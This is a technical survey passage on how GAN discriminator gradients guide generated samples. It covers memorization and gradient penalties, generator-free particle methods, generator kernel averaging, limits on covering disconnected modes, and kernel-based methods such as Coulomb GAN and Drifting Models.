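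Some limit is still needed with the linear loss, because the discriminator's score keeps growing during training and its slope depends on how long training lasts. If $f_0=0$, the discriminator's kernel norm (a measure of how large and how rough a function is) equals $t$ times the MMD. With an RBF kernel of width $s$, a function of norm $B$ has slope at most $B/s$, so stopping early limits the slope. The result is good evidence that the limit need not be a penalty or a constraint, but weaker evidence that a discriminator needs no limit at all.

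The infinite-width model cannot learn features because its kernel is fixed before training, whereas a discriminator used in practice learns which patterns separate real images from generated ones. Franceschi and colleagues know of no analysis that covers spectral normalization, and they leave combining a neural discriminator with a Lipschitz constraint to later work. They also have no exact solution for the original GAN's logistic loss.

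A newer application, adversarial training of physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), gives some support to the emphasis on training time. A PINN learns a function that satisfies a differential equation, and the discriminator compares the equation's errors at many points with the ideal error of zero. The generated and real distributions hardly overlap until the equation is solved, so the theory of optimal discriminators predicts failure, yet the method often works. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (Cao, So and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel account to this case. On a two-dimensional Laplace equation, the final error was lowest at intermediate ratios of generator steps to discriminator steps and rose toward both ends of the tested range, 1000:1 to 1:1000. An undertrained discriminator gave an unreliable gradient, and an overtrained one gave a weak or poorly scaled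 gradient. This discriminator takes a single number as its input, though, so the best ratio for images may be quite different.

### When the discriminator memorizes

A discriminator trained for long enough on a finite set of samples memorizes them, a possibility that Sinn and Rawat raised. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) describes the training set as mislabelled, because a generated image is labelled "fake" even when it looks completely real. Training therefore pushes the discriminator to separate the real and generated samples perfectly, however good the generator is, whereas the ideal discriminator would approach a constant output as the generator improved.

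A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 10,000 iterations on samples from two Gaussians, had a score surface that looked nothing like the ideal one. Using a larger sample, big enough to describe both Gaussians well, did not fix this.

Memorizing also makes the gradient explode. Suppose the discriminator gives every real point a probability of at least 0.55 and every generated point at most 0.45. Its average slope between a real and a generated point at distance $d$ is then at least $0.1/d$, which is 1 when $d = 0.1$ and 100 when $d = 0.001$. The gradient can be close to zero at the training points and very large just beside them. Thanh-Tung and colleagues add that one generated sample with an exploding gradient can dominate the average over a batch and pull many other samples toward the same real point.

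A network that separates the two lists in this way needs about as many parameters as there are numbers in its training set. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 generated ones, that is about 300 million, although deeper networks can do it with fewer.

Limited training prevents much of this. Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove, for a linear discriminator, that a fixed number of steps per generator update cannot keep it close to its optimum as the generated points approach the real ones. The kernel formulas show the same effect in a nonlinear case. Take one real and one generated point at distance $d$, the least-squares loss, an RBF kernel of width 1 and a discriminator that starts from zero. The gap between the two scores after time $t$ is

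$$2\left(1 - e^{-2t(1-k)}\right), \qquad k = e^{-d^2/2}$$

At $d=0.1$ and $t=1$, the gap is 0.02 and the slope at the generated point is 0.2. At $d=0.01$ the slope falls to 0.02, so a briefly trained discriminator gets flatter as the points approach each other. At $d=0.1$ and $t=300$, the gap is 1.9 and the slope is 19, and this fully trained discriminator gets steeper as the points get closer. Franceschi and colleagues write that such a discriminator has bounded gradients however long it trains, which is true for a fixed set of points, but the bound grows as the real and generated points get closer.

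The experiments of Thanh-Tung and colleagues fit this. Gradients exploded occasionally when the generator and discriminator had equal learning rates. When the discriminator had the larger learning rate, a common way to stabilize GANs, the explosions persisted throughout training.

### A penalty between real and generated points

If the generated distribution matches the real one, the ideal discriminator is flat everywhere on the data. Thanh-Tung and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the discriminator's objective that pulls its slope to zero at random points $\tilde x$ on the straight lines between real and generated samples:

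$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|\nabla D(\tilde x)\|^2\big], \qquad \tilde x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)y, \quad \alpha \text{ uniform on } [0,1]$$

WGAN-GP samples its penalty at the same points but pushes the slope toward 1. With a slope of 1, the score can rise by the full distance between a real image and a generated one. Two random images are many units apart, so the discriminator can still memorize. A zero-centred penalty at the training points alone doesn't prevent this either, because the discriminator can be flat at each point and steep in between.

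The penalty also encourages the discriminator to spread its slope evenly rather than concentrate it where generated samples crowd around a few real ones. For a given average squared slope, the average slope along the lines is highest when the slope is the same everywhere.

In the two-Gaussian test, the discriminator with this penalty came closest to the ideal surface. On handwritten digits, with five discriminator steps per generator step, the GAN with this penalty produced recognizable digits after 1,000 iterations, while a GAN with no penalty and GANs with the other penalties had learned nothing after 10,000. On ImageNet, its Inception scores were consistently higher than those of a GAN that penalized only the training points, and both scored much higher than WGAN-GP.

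Another test used eight Gaussians on a circle, scaled up tenfold to imitate the distances between images. Only the GAN with the new penalty learned the distribution. It also placed some samples on the circle between the clusters. Thanh-Tung and colleagues count these as good generalization, but they could just as plausibly be mistakes, because the real mixture has very little probability there. Contrary to their claim, the penalty does not guarantee generalization. The lines can pass through regions far from any data, and with a very large $\lambda$ the discriminator no longer separates anything.

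### Accurate scores with inaccurate slopes

Overfitting is harmful because the generator uses the slope of the score, while the discriminator's loss depends on the score's value. Suppose the score is correct except for an added ripple, $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The score is then off by at most 0.01, so the loss barely changes, but the slope is off by up to 10. In the example of two Gaussians three units apart, the true gradient was only 3.

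*Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) studies discriminators that refine a trained diffusion model. The sampler adds the discriminator's input gradient to the model's own estimate of the direction. The paper proves that a discriminator can have a low cross-entropy loss and still leave the refined samples arbitrarily far from the data. A second theorem, for one-dimensional data, shows that when a discriminator fits its training set almost perfectly although the real and generated distributions overlap, the squared error of its gradient grows without limit as the training loss falls. The error also grows with the number of training points, because more points lie closer together and the discriminator's output has to swing between high and low over shorter distances.

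Their remedy is to train the discriminator's gradient directly, by regressing it on a target computed from noisy real images and the diffusion model's score estimate. An ordinary GAN generator has no score estimate, so it cannot use this method unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model alone had an FID of 1.96. Guidance by an ordinary discriminator improved it to 1.94, and the new training improved it to 1.91, with about four times the memory. Results on a dataset of human faces and one of animal faces followed the same pattern, with similarly small gains. The ordinary discriminators helped slightly on all three datasets, so their gradients were better than the theorems' worst case.

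Noise may also reduce overfitting. *ZeroDiff++* (2026), a paper on recognizing classes that have no training images, proves a tighter upper bound on the gap between training and validation performance for a discriminator trained on noisy data than for one trained on clean data. The proof assumes that the two discriminators have comparable capacity, and a tighter bound does not prove that the gap is smaller.

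### Do image gradients look like anything?

The gradient that moves a generated image is also what attackers use to build adversarial examples. In *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested a discriminator with a residual architecture that classified 98% of real images correctly. When they used the signs of the gradient to change each pixel value by at most 1/255, its accuracy on them fell to 50%.

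They then added adversarial training, in which the discriminator follows each ordinary step with another on real images altered in this way, still labelled as real. Accuracy on the altered images rose to 93%. They also plotted the input gradients of a DCGAN discriminator on photographs of faces. Before adversarial training the gradients looked like noise, and afterwards they showed the outlines of faces.

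| Generator and dataset | FID, standard training | FID, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 28.05 | 25.50 |
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 20.45 | 10.90 |
| ResNet, CelebA faces | 25.72 | 11.71 |
| ResNet, bedrooms | 175.70 | 45.96 |

Two controls show that the gain comes from the direction of the change. Repeating the step on unaltered images gave about the same FID as the standard GAN, and altering the images with random noise gave a slightly worse FID. FID improved only when the size of the change was between about 0.5/255 and 3/255.

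The pictures of gradients are weaker evidence. They show gradients at real photographs, not at the generated images that the discriminator is supposed to move. The standard DCGAN also learned to draw faces, so a gradient that looks like noise to a person can still carry information that a generator can use. Liu and colleagues show that, for small changes to the images, adversarial training roughly amounts to penalizing the size of the input gradient at real images. The improvement in FID may therefore come from a smoother discriminator rather than from gradients that resemble faces.

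### When data are scarce

Overfitting should be worst with few training images. In *DigGAN*, Fang, Sun and Schwing (2022) trained BigGAN, a large image GAN, on all of CIFAR-100 and on random fractions of it. FID was 13.5 with the full dataset, 33.6 with 20% of the images and 73.0 with 10%. They also measured the length of the discriminator's input gradient at real images and at generated images. The difference between the two lengths grew as the data shrank, even with data augmentation.

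Fang and colleagues suspect that this gap makes training unstable, because the discriminator then responds faster to changes in one kind of image than in the other. When they penalized the squared gap, FID with 10% of the data fell from 73.0 to 27.6. Results were more mixed in a toy experiment with real points at 0 and 4. The gap rose sharply just before an ordinary GAN got stuck producing only 0, but it was below 0.00001 in a similar stuck state that they constructed, so a small gap does not show that training is healthy. The gap also compares only the gradients' lengths, not their directions.

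Their comparison with other penalties included R1 and R2, which penalize the squared gradient only at real samples and only at generated samples, respectively. Neither should stop a discriminator from memorizing, because of the loophole that Thanh-Tung and colleagues described: a network can be flat at every training point and steep in between. With 10% of CIFAR-100, however, R1 lowered FID from 73.0 to 40.6 and R2 lowered it to 34.4. With the full dataset, both made FID slightly worse. Training with these penalties apparently does not find such a memorizing network easily.

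## Does it matter that a generator network is updated, and not the samples themselves?

Because all samples share the generator's parameters, training could fail even if every gradient pointed the right way. To test the gradients on their own, several groups have removed the generator and moved samples directly along the discriminator's gradients.

### Samples that follow a chain of critics

In *Trust the Critics*, Milne, Bilocq and Nachman (2021) begin with images of pure noise. They train a critic to separate the noise from real images, move every noise image one step along the critic's gradient, train a new critic on the moved images, and repeat. To make a new image, they draw fresh noise and take the same steps with the stored critics. They used 20 critics for handwritten digits and for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 40 for CIFAR-10. Each critic trained for 5,000 steps.

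The optimal critic's gradient gives only a direction, so Milne and colleagues set the length of each step to 90% of the critic's current estimate of the Wasserstein-1 distance. With the usual penalty coefficient of 10, the estimates were too high, as the two-point calculation for a soft penalty predicts, and the steps were too long, so they raised the coefficient to 1,000.

They also proved how fast the method converges when each critic is optimal. If a step is shorter than the shortest distance any sample has to travel, no sample overshoots, and the Wasserstein-1 distance falls by exactly the length of the step. Steps equal to a fraction $\theta$ of the Wasserstein-1 distance then multiply it by $1-\theta$ each time. With $\theta=0.9$, however, the first step meets the condition only if the shortest distance at the start is more than 90% of the average, and the second only if it is more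 than 99%. Pure noise is roughly equally far from most images, so the first step may meet the condition, but the theorem covers almost none of the later steps.

The method's drawbacks are the time and memory it requires. Samples used to train a late critic must first pass through all the earlier critics, so training time grows with the square of the number of critics.

### One discriminator for the whole path

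In their paper on particle models, Franceschi and colleagues replace the chain of critics with a single discriminator that takes time as an extra input, a method they call Discriminator Flow. Each training step draws a real image, a noise image and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. The noise image moves along the current discriminator's gradient until time $t$, and the discriminator then learns to distinguish the result from the real image at that time. Generating an image requires following the gradient from time 0 to time 1, which took 25 steps for faces and 64 or 128 for digits.

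The table compares both methods with GANs from the same papers. The FIDs of the two papers are not comparable with each other.

| Method without a generator | Dataset | FID | FID of the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the Critics | Handwritten digits | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| Trust the Critics | Fashion-MNIST | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Trust the Critics | CIFAR-10 | 27.3 | 29.2 |
| Discriminator Flow | Handwritten digits | 4 | 3 |
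| Discriminator Flow | CelebA faces | 41 | 19 |

Milne and colleagues compared their method with WGAN-GP, using the same critic architecture and the same number of training batches. When they started from the output of an untrained generator instead of Gaussian noise, their FIDs were slightly higher but still lower than the GAN's on all three datasets. The comparison on faces is less controlled, because Franceschi and colleagues used a different discriminator architecture for the GAN and had far less accumulated experience to draw on when tuning the new method. Discriminator Flow also took about 24 hours to train on digits, against one hour for the GAN.

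In both methods, only the discriminators' gradients turn noise into images. The resulting digits and faces are therefore good evidence that a trained discriminator's gradient leads toward the data, even from far away. A GAN's samples are weaker evidence, because a convolutional generator tends to produce image-like patterns anyway.

### Refining the samples of a finished GAN

Most users discard the discriminator after training, but Ansari, Ang and Soh (2020), in *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow*, use it to improve the generator's samples. The simplest version of their method moves each sample along the input gradient in small steps, with optional random noise. On a two-dimensional dataset of 25 Gaussian clusters, this raised the share of samples within four standard deviations of a cluster from 26.5% to 89.5%.

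With images, the same procedure produced visible artifacts. The discriminator had learned to compare real data with the generator's original samples, so its estimate of the density ratio became outdated as the samples moved, and the errors built up from step to step. (Discriminator Flow avoids this problem because its discriminator trains on partly moved samples.) Ansari and colleagues solved it by moving the noise vector instead of the image. For the KL divergence, the update is

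$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z)) + \sqrt{2\eta\gamma}\;\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\gamma$ sets its strength. The method also works well with $\gamma=0$.

| GAN | Dataset | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 28.37 | 24.68 |
| DCGAN with spectral normalization | CIFAR-10 | 20.90 | 15.30 |
| ResNet with spectral normalization | CIFAR-10 | 14.10 | 9.62 |
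| WGAN-GP | STL-10 photographs | 51.50 | 39.07 |
| DCGAN with spectral normalization | STL-10 photographs | 41.86 | 34.60 |

Every refined image is still an output of the same generator, made from a different noise vector. So the generators could already make better images than they usually did, and the discriminator's gradient still contained information that they had not learned in training. The theory doesn't fully explain the gains, since a WGAN-GP critic does not estimate a density ratio. Ansari and colleagues also have no rule for when to stop refining, and they warn that long runs may change an image's colours or the orientation of its subject.

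Discriminators can correct diffusion models in a similar way. The discriminator guidance that Verine and colleagues studied, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, brought only small gains on CIFAR-10. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, got larger ones by building the discriminator out of the diffusion model itself. They copy a trained model, freeze the original, and define the score as

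$$f(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the density of the trainable copy and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of the frozen original. They then train the copy with the ordinary discriminator loss, to separate real images from the original's samples. The optimal score is $\log(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the loss is lowest when $p_\theta = p$. Rearranging the definition gives

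$$\nabla \log p_\theta = \nabla \log p_{\mathrm{ref}} + \nabla f$$

which means that the copy has absorbed the correction that guidance would add during sampling. FID fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, from 1.58 to 0.97 on ImageNet-64 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels. Each round of this training took less than 1% of the epochs of the original training.

### The generator averages the pushes

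To put the generator back, write $v(z) = w(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)$ for the push on the sample $x = G_\theta(z)$. With very small steps, and leaving out the learning rate, the usual generator update changes the parameters at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[J_\theta(z')^\top v(z')\big]$$

The sample made from $z$ moves because the parameters do, so its velocity is the Jacobian at $z$ times that rate:

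$$\frac{dx}{dt} = J_\theta(z)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[K(z,z')\,v(z')\big], \qquad K(z,z') = J_\theta(z)\,J_\theta(z')^\top$$

This formula comes from Franceschi and colleagues. $K$ is the generator's neural tangent kernel, which determines how much a push on one sample moves another. Each sample's motion is a kernel-weighted average of the pushes on all samples, so the generator smooths the field of pushes. The weights need not be positive or add up to one, and because $K$ is a matrix, it can also change a push's direction. The samples would behave like free particles only if $K$ were zero for every pair of different noise vectors and left each sample's own push unchanged.

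Take a generator that can only shift its output, $G_\theta(z) = z + \theta$. The noise is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and $\theta = 0$, so the samples are at $-1$ and $+1$. The real data are at $-2$ and $+2$. A Wasserstein critic pushes the left sample to the left with strength 1 and the right sample to the right with strength 1, and both pushes are correct. The Jacobian is 1 for both samples, so $K=1$ for every pair and each sample moves at the rate

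$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(+1) = 0$$

Nothing moves, and no shift would reduce the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is 1 for every shift of up to one unit in either direction and larger beyond that.

If the generator can also stretch its output, so that $G(z) = az + \theta$ with $a=1$ at the start, the kernel becomes $K(z,z') = 1 + zz'$, which is 2 between a sample and itself and 0 between the two samples. Each sample then moves at exactly the velocity of its own push, and the generator reaches the data at $a=2$. The discriminator and its gradients were the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which movements the parameters allow.

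Averaging can also send a sample the wrong way. If the shift-only generator has three equally likely samples, with pushes of $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, all three move right at a rate of one third, including the one whose push points left. The formula does guarantee agreement on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[v(z)\cdot \tfrac{dx}{dt}\big] = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[J_\theta(z)^\top v(z)\big]\Big\|^2 \ge 0$$

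A small enough step on the generator therefore lowers its loss against the current discriminator, unless the pushes cancel completely, as in the first example.

### How far samples stray from their gradients

In WGANs trained on handwritten digits, Milne and colleagues measured the cosine between the critic's gradient at a generated image and the direction in which a generator update would move that image. They used two architectures, InfoGAN and DCGAN, and averaged over 256 images in each of five training runs.

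| Stage of training | Cosine, InfoGAN | FID, InfoGAN | Cosine, DCGAN | FID, DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.49 | 410 | 0.44 | 414 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 23 | 0.09 | 41 |
| Late | 0.10 | 22 | 0.09 | 31 |

Two random directions in the 784 dimensions of a digit image typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so late in training the samples follow their gradients only a little better than chance. A noticeable share of the samples had negative cosines, meaning they moved against their gradients. Milne and colleagues suggest this may be why a generator stops improving before it matches the data.

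Their image results suggest that the loss of direction matters less than these cosines imply. Moving samples directly gives perfect alignment with the critic's gradient, yet it improved FID on the same digits only from 20.9 to 18.0. The critic's gradients contain errors, and averaging over many samples may cancel some of them. Late in training, each image's gradient may also consist largely of small corrections specific to that image, which shared parameters can't make all at once.

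Smoothing also limits which signals a generator can use. When Franceschi and colleagues added random jitter to the pushes during generator training, as some diffusion samplers do, FID often got worse. They suggest that a generator's architecture has to suit the field its samples are meant to follow.

### Why samples move together

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, add up these movements over a whole training run. They start from a 2020 result by Domingos, who showed that a model trained by gradient descent makes predictions that are sums over its training examples. Each example's weight depends on how closely the model's gradient at that example aligned with its gradient at the new input during training. Guo and colleagues extend this result to random batches and to optimizers such as Adam, and then apply the batch version to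 a GAN generator. With the saturating loss and an optimal discriminator at every step, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_T(z)\big] \approx G_0(z) + \mathbb{E}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}_{z'}\Big[K_t(z,z')\,D^*(x')\,\big(\nabla\log p(x') - \nabla\log q_t(x')\big)\Big]\,dt$$

where $x' = G_t(z')$ and the error is proportional to the learning rate. The final image is thus the untrained generator's image plus every push that any sample received during training, weighted by the kernel at the time.

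Mode collapse can spread this way. When samples from a small group of noise vectors receive most of the push, the update fits that group but also moves every other sample whose Jacobian aligns with the group's. Samples from many different noise vectors then drift toward the same region of the data. Guo and colleagues contrast this with diffusion models, whose networks take the noise level as an input. The kernel between distant noise levels is small, so a correction at one level mostly affects nearby levels.

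They acknowledge that their account does not explain how collapse begins. The formula describes how a preference for one region spreads once it exists, but the preference has to come from the discriminator and the course of training. They have tested the kernel only on classifiers and regression networks. In the classifiers, the kernel mixed the classes at the start and separated them after training. If a generator's kernel came to separate its modes in the same way, pushing one mode would no longer move the others, but nobody has yet shown that this happens.

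Franceschi and colleagues offer weak experimental evidence that the generator causes collapse. Among the models they tested, only those with a generator collapsed. But their main example, a generator trained on score differences without a discriminator, collapsed on digits after they deliberately made the attraction twice as strong as the repulsion. That imbalance favours the densest parts of the data with or without a generator.

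### Gaps that a continuous generator cannot leave empty

Even a generator that could move every sample as the discriminator's gradient directs would produce a connected set of outputs, because Gaussian noise fills a connected region and a network is a continuous function. If the real data consist of separate clusters, such as shoes and shirts, a generator that covers both must also place some samples between them.

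Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, worked out how many. Let $D$ be the distance between two clusters and $L$ the generator's Lipschitz constant with respect to its noise. Crossing the gap requires a change of at least $D/L$ in the noise, so the noise vectors that lead to one cluster must be at least that far from those that lead to the other. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the separating region has the least probability when it is a flat slab. If the generator gives both clusters equal shares, the share of its samples that lie outside the real data is then at least

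$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2L}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. (The bound that Tanielian and colleagues state is slightly looser.) With $L=D$ at least 38% of samples miss the data, with $L=10D$ at least 4%, and with $L=100D$ at least 0.4%. No finite slope brings the share to zero.

The problem gets worse with more clusters. Tanielian and colleagues consider $M$ equally likely clusters at least $D$ apart and assume that the generator divides the noise evenly among them. They prove an upper bound on precision, the share of generated samples that lie within the real data. With $L=D$ and every cluster covered, precision is at most 33% for 100 clusters and 21% for 1,000. In their two-dimensional experiments, precision fell close to zero with 25 clusters set far apart, which agrees with the trend.

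*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of equal shares and bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. For two separate clusters that each hold half the data, the distance between the generated and real distributions is at least $\Phi(D/2L) - \tfrac12$, which is 0.19 when $L=D$. A generator can reduce the number of stray samples by neglecting one cluster, but it still cannot match the data.

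They also consider clusters that overlap slightly. To reproduce a mixture of two Gaussians with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, a generator needs

$$L \ge \sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\|m_2-m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2} - \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)^2}{2}\right)$$

For the earlier example of two equal clusters at $-4$ and $4$ with variance 1, this gives $e^8$, or about 2,981. A generator that has learned only the right-hand cluster can have a slope of 1, so to recover the missing cluster, it must be pushed toward that cluster and also become thousands of times steeper at some value of its noise input.

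Designers of GANs usually try to avoid a steep generator to keep training stable. BigGAN uses spectral normalization in its generator, and StyleGAN2 penalizes its generator's Jacobian. Salmona and colleagues call this a provable trade-off between stability and covering separate modes. Their theorems prove only that covering separate modes requires a steep generator, while the claim that steep generators train badly rests on practical experience.

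One remedy is to discard the samples that fall in the gaps. Tanielian and colleagues reasoned that a generator's output should change as fast as possible with the noise where it crosses a gap, so they rejected the samples where it changes fastest. On a mixture of nine Gaussians, keeping the 70% of samples where the output changes slowest gave almost perfect precision. On handwritten digits, keeping 80% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% and lowered recall, the share of real data that the generator covers, from 93.7% to 91.8%. Many of the rejected digits were ambiguous, such as shapes halfway between a 0 and a 6. But a version of FID computed with a digit classifier worsened from 24.3 to 33.1.

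Another remedy is to use several generators instead of one whose output is connected. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) trained a WGAN-GP on separate line segments, and its generator covered them with one connected shape that included points off the segments. Ten generators, with a learned probability of using each, reproduced the right number of segments and kept them separate.

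Moving samples in many continuous steps also eases the limit, because the slopes of successive steps multiply. In the example that needs a slope of 2,981, 25 steps are enough if each stretches the space between the clusters by a factor of 1.38. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models reproduced separate modes while their networks kept fairly small Lipschitz constants. When Franceschi and colleagues gradually changed the starting noise for handwritten digits, the models with a generator turned one digit smoothly into another, while Discriminator Flow and the diffusion model often jumped from one digit to the next.

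## Can the direction be computed without a discriminator network?

A discriminator's gradient moves generated samples toward real ones and away from each other. A kernel can estimate both directions from a batch of samples, so in low dimensions no discriminator is needed. But on images, the methods that produce good samples still measure similarity with a trained network.

### Samples as electric charges

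Unterthiner, Nessler and colleagues introduced the Coulomb GAN in 2017. They treated real and generated samples as opposite electric charges, so that real samples attract generated ones and generated samples repel each other. The potential $w(x)$ is the witness function of the MMD, the average similarity to real samples minus the average similarity to generated ones, with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \frac{1}{(\|x-y\|^2+\epsilon^2)^{d/2}}$$

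Generated samples move along $\nabla w$. Here $k$ is the Plummer kernel, a softened version of the electrostatic potential, in which $\epsilon$ keeps the force finite when two samples meet. Its pull weakens as a power of the distance. With $d=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, a real sample pulls with strength 0.35 at distance 1 and 0.04 at distance 5. The Gaussian kernel in the particle tests of Franceschi and colleagues gave a pull of 0.005 at distance 5.

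Unterthiner and colleagues proved that this game has only one Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither network can do better by changing alone), where the generated distribution equals the real one. The reason is easiest to see with the exact electrostatic kernel, for which the curvature of the potential at a point, summed over all directions, is proportional to the charge density, $p-q$. If no force acts on any generated sample, the potential is flat throughout the region the samples fill, so its curvature is zero and $p=q$ there. All the generated probability lies in that region, so all the real probability must too.

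This argument assumes that the generated samples fill a region with some volume, but an image generator usually covers only a thin set. The exact kernel is also unusable for images, because in $n$ dimensions its force at distance $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{n-1}$. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 dimensions, doubling the distance divides the force by $2^{3071}$. Practical versions need a much smaller exponent.

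The Coulomb GAN still has a discriminator, which learns to output the potential. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with computing the forces from each batch. The learned potential is less noisy, but it is wrong whenever the discriminator lags behind the generator.

### Following the MMD

Arbel, Korba and colleagues studied the motion along $\nabla w$ in 2019 for smooth kernels in general, without a discriminator. As Gretton, Wenliang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models*, it is the Wasserstein gradient flow of half the squared MMD, so

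$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\mathrm{MMD}^2 = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\|\nabla w(x)\|^2$$

The MMD therefore never rises, but it can stop falling before it reaches zero. Arbel and colleagues proved convergence under a condition on the path that the particles take. In plain terms, there must be a constant $C$ such that, at every moment and for every smooth function $g$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[g]-\mathbb{E}_q[g]\big| \le C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

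If $g=w$, the left-hand side equals $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The particles must then move fast when the MMD is large, and solving the resulting inequality gives $\mathrm{MMD}^2 \le C^2/(2t)$. The condition depends on the whole path, so nobody can check it before running the flow.

Collapsed samples violate this condition. Suppose that half the real data are at $-0.5$ and half at $0.5$, that every generated sample is at 0, and that the kernel is $e^{-\|x-y\|^2}$. The two halves of the data pull the samples equally in opposite directions, and the samples do not repel each other because the kernel's gradient is zero at distance zero. The samples therefore stay at 0, and the squared MMD stays at 0.13. If the samples have even a slight spread, repulsion drives them apart and they escape the collapse. Arbel and colleagues used this in their remedy, which evaluates the gradient at randomly shifted positions.

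### Drifting Models

In February 2026 Deng and colleagues introduced Drifting Models, which train a one-step image generator with forces computed from each batch. Write $m_p(x)$ for the average of the real points, weighted by their similarity to $x$, and $m_q(x)$ for the same average over generated points. The drifting field is the difference:

$$V_{p,q}(x) = m_p(x) - m_q(x), \qquad m_p(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[k(x,y)\,y]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[k(x,y)]}$$

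Their usual kernel is the Laplace kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau}$, whose bandwidth $\tau$ sets how far away a point can be and still count as near. The division is the main difference from the MMD flow, where the force on a sample far from all real data is almost zero. With the division, only relative distances matter, so if there is a single real point, the attraction equals the full displacement to it, however far away it is.

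The field is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two distributions flips its sign: $V_{p,q}=-V_{q,p}$. When the distributions match ($q=p$), the field equals its own negative, so it must be zero and samples stop moving.

An antisymmetric field can be zero everywhere even when $q \neq p$. For example, a field that moves every sample by the difference between the real and generated means is antisymmetric, and it is zero whenever the means are equal. For the field above with a Gaussian kernel, Deng and colleagues prove that $V=0$ everywhere implies $q=p$. For the Laplace kernel, they prove this when both distributions are Gaussian and give a heuristic argument for other cases.

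Each training step draws noise, generates samples $x=G_\theta(z)$, computes their displaced positions $x+V(x)$, freezes these as targets, and takes a gradient step on

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\big\|G_\theta(z) - \mathrm{frozen}\big(x+V(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

The loss equals the average of $\|V\|^2$, but its gradient is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_z[J_\theta(z)^\top V(x)]$, because the targets are held fixed during differentiation. This is the GAN generator's update with $V$ in place of the weighted input gradient, so the generator still averages the pushes over samples. Gretton and colleagues prove that when $V$ is the exact velocity of a Wasserstein gradient flow, the step also descends the flow's functional. They warn against minimizing $\|V\|^2$ directly, because the generator could collapse its samples to make the two forces cancel.

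On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the best model reached an FID of 1.54 when it generated a compressed image for a separate decoder, and 1.61 when it generated pixels directly. The best earlier one-step method scored 1.72, and the best GAN, StyleGAN-XL, scored 2.30. Recall was 0.62, compared with 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, and precision was similar.

The FID makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Deng and colleagues compute the field on features from an image encoder they fine-tuned with ImageNet's labels, and FID compares features from an ImageNet classifier. Without the fine-tuning, the FID was 1.72.

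In shorter runs, they deliberately unbalanced the two forces.

| Field | FID |
|---|---|
| Attraction − repulsion | 8.46 |
| 1.5 × attraction − repulsion | 41.05 |
| Attraction − 1.5 × repulsion | 46.28 |
| 2 × attraction − repulsion | 86.16 |
| Attraction − 2 × repulsion | 112.84 |
| Attraction only | 177.14 |

A field that was not antisymmetric but still vanished at $q=p$ scored 8.48, so what matters is the balance at the solution.

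### Two real points and two generated ones

Suppose the real points are at 0 and 4, the generated points are at 1 and 1.5, and the kernel is the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two points. The repulsion on each generated point excludes the point itself, as in Deng and colleagues' code.

For the sample at 1, the real point at 0 has weight $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ and the one at 4 has weight $e^{-9}\approx 0.0001$, so the attraction is $-1.00$. The only other generated point is 0.5 to the right, so the repulsion adds $-0.50$, and the field is about $-1.50$. For the sample at 1.5, the weights are 0.105 and 0.002, the attraction is $-1.43$, the repulsion is $+0.50$, and the field is about $-0.93$. Both samples move toward the real point at 0, while the point at 4, which is half of the real data, attracts them very little.

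In such a tiny batch, leaving a sample out of its own repulsion can make the field far from zero even when the generated points match the data. If the generated points are exactly on 0 and 4, the data barely pull each one away from its position, but the other generated point repels it fully. The field is then about $-4$ at 0 and $+4$ at 4. With many generated samples, leaving one out changes the average very little.

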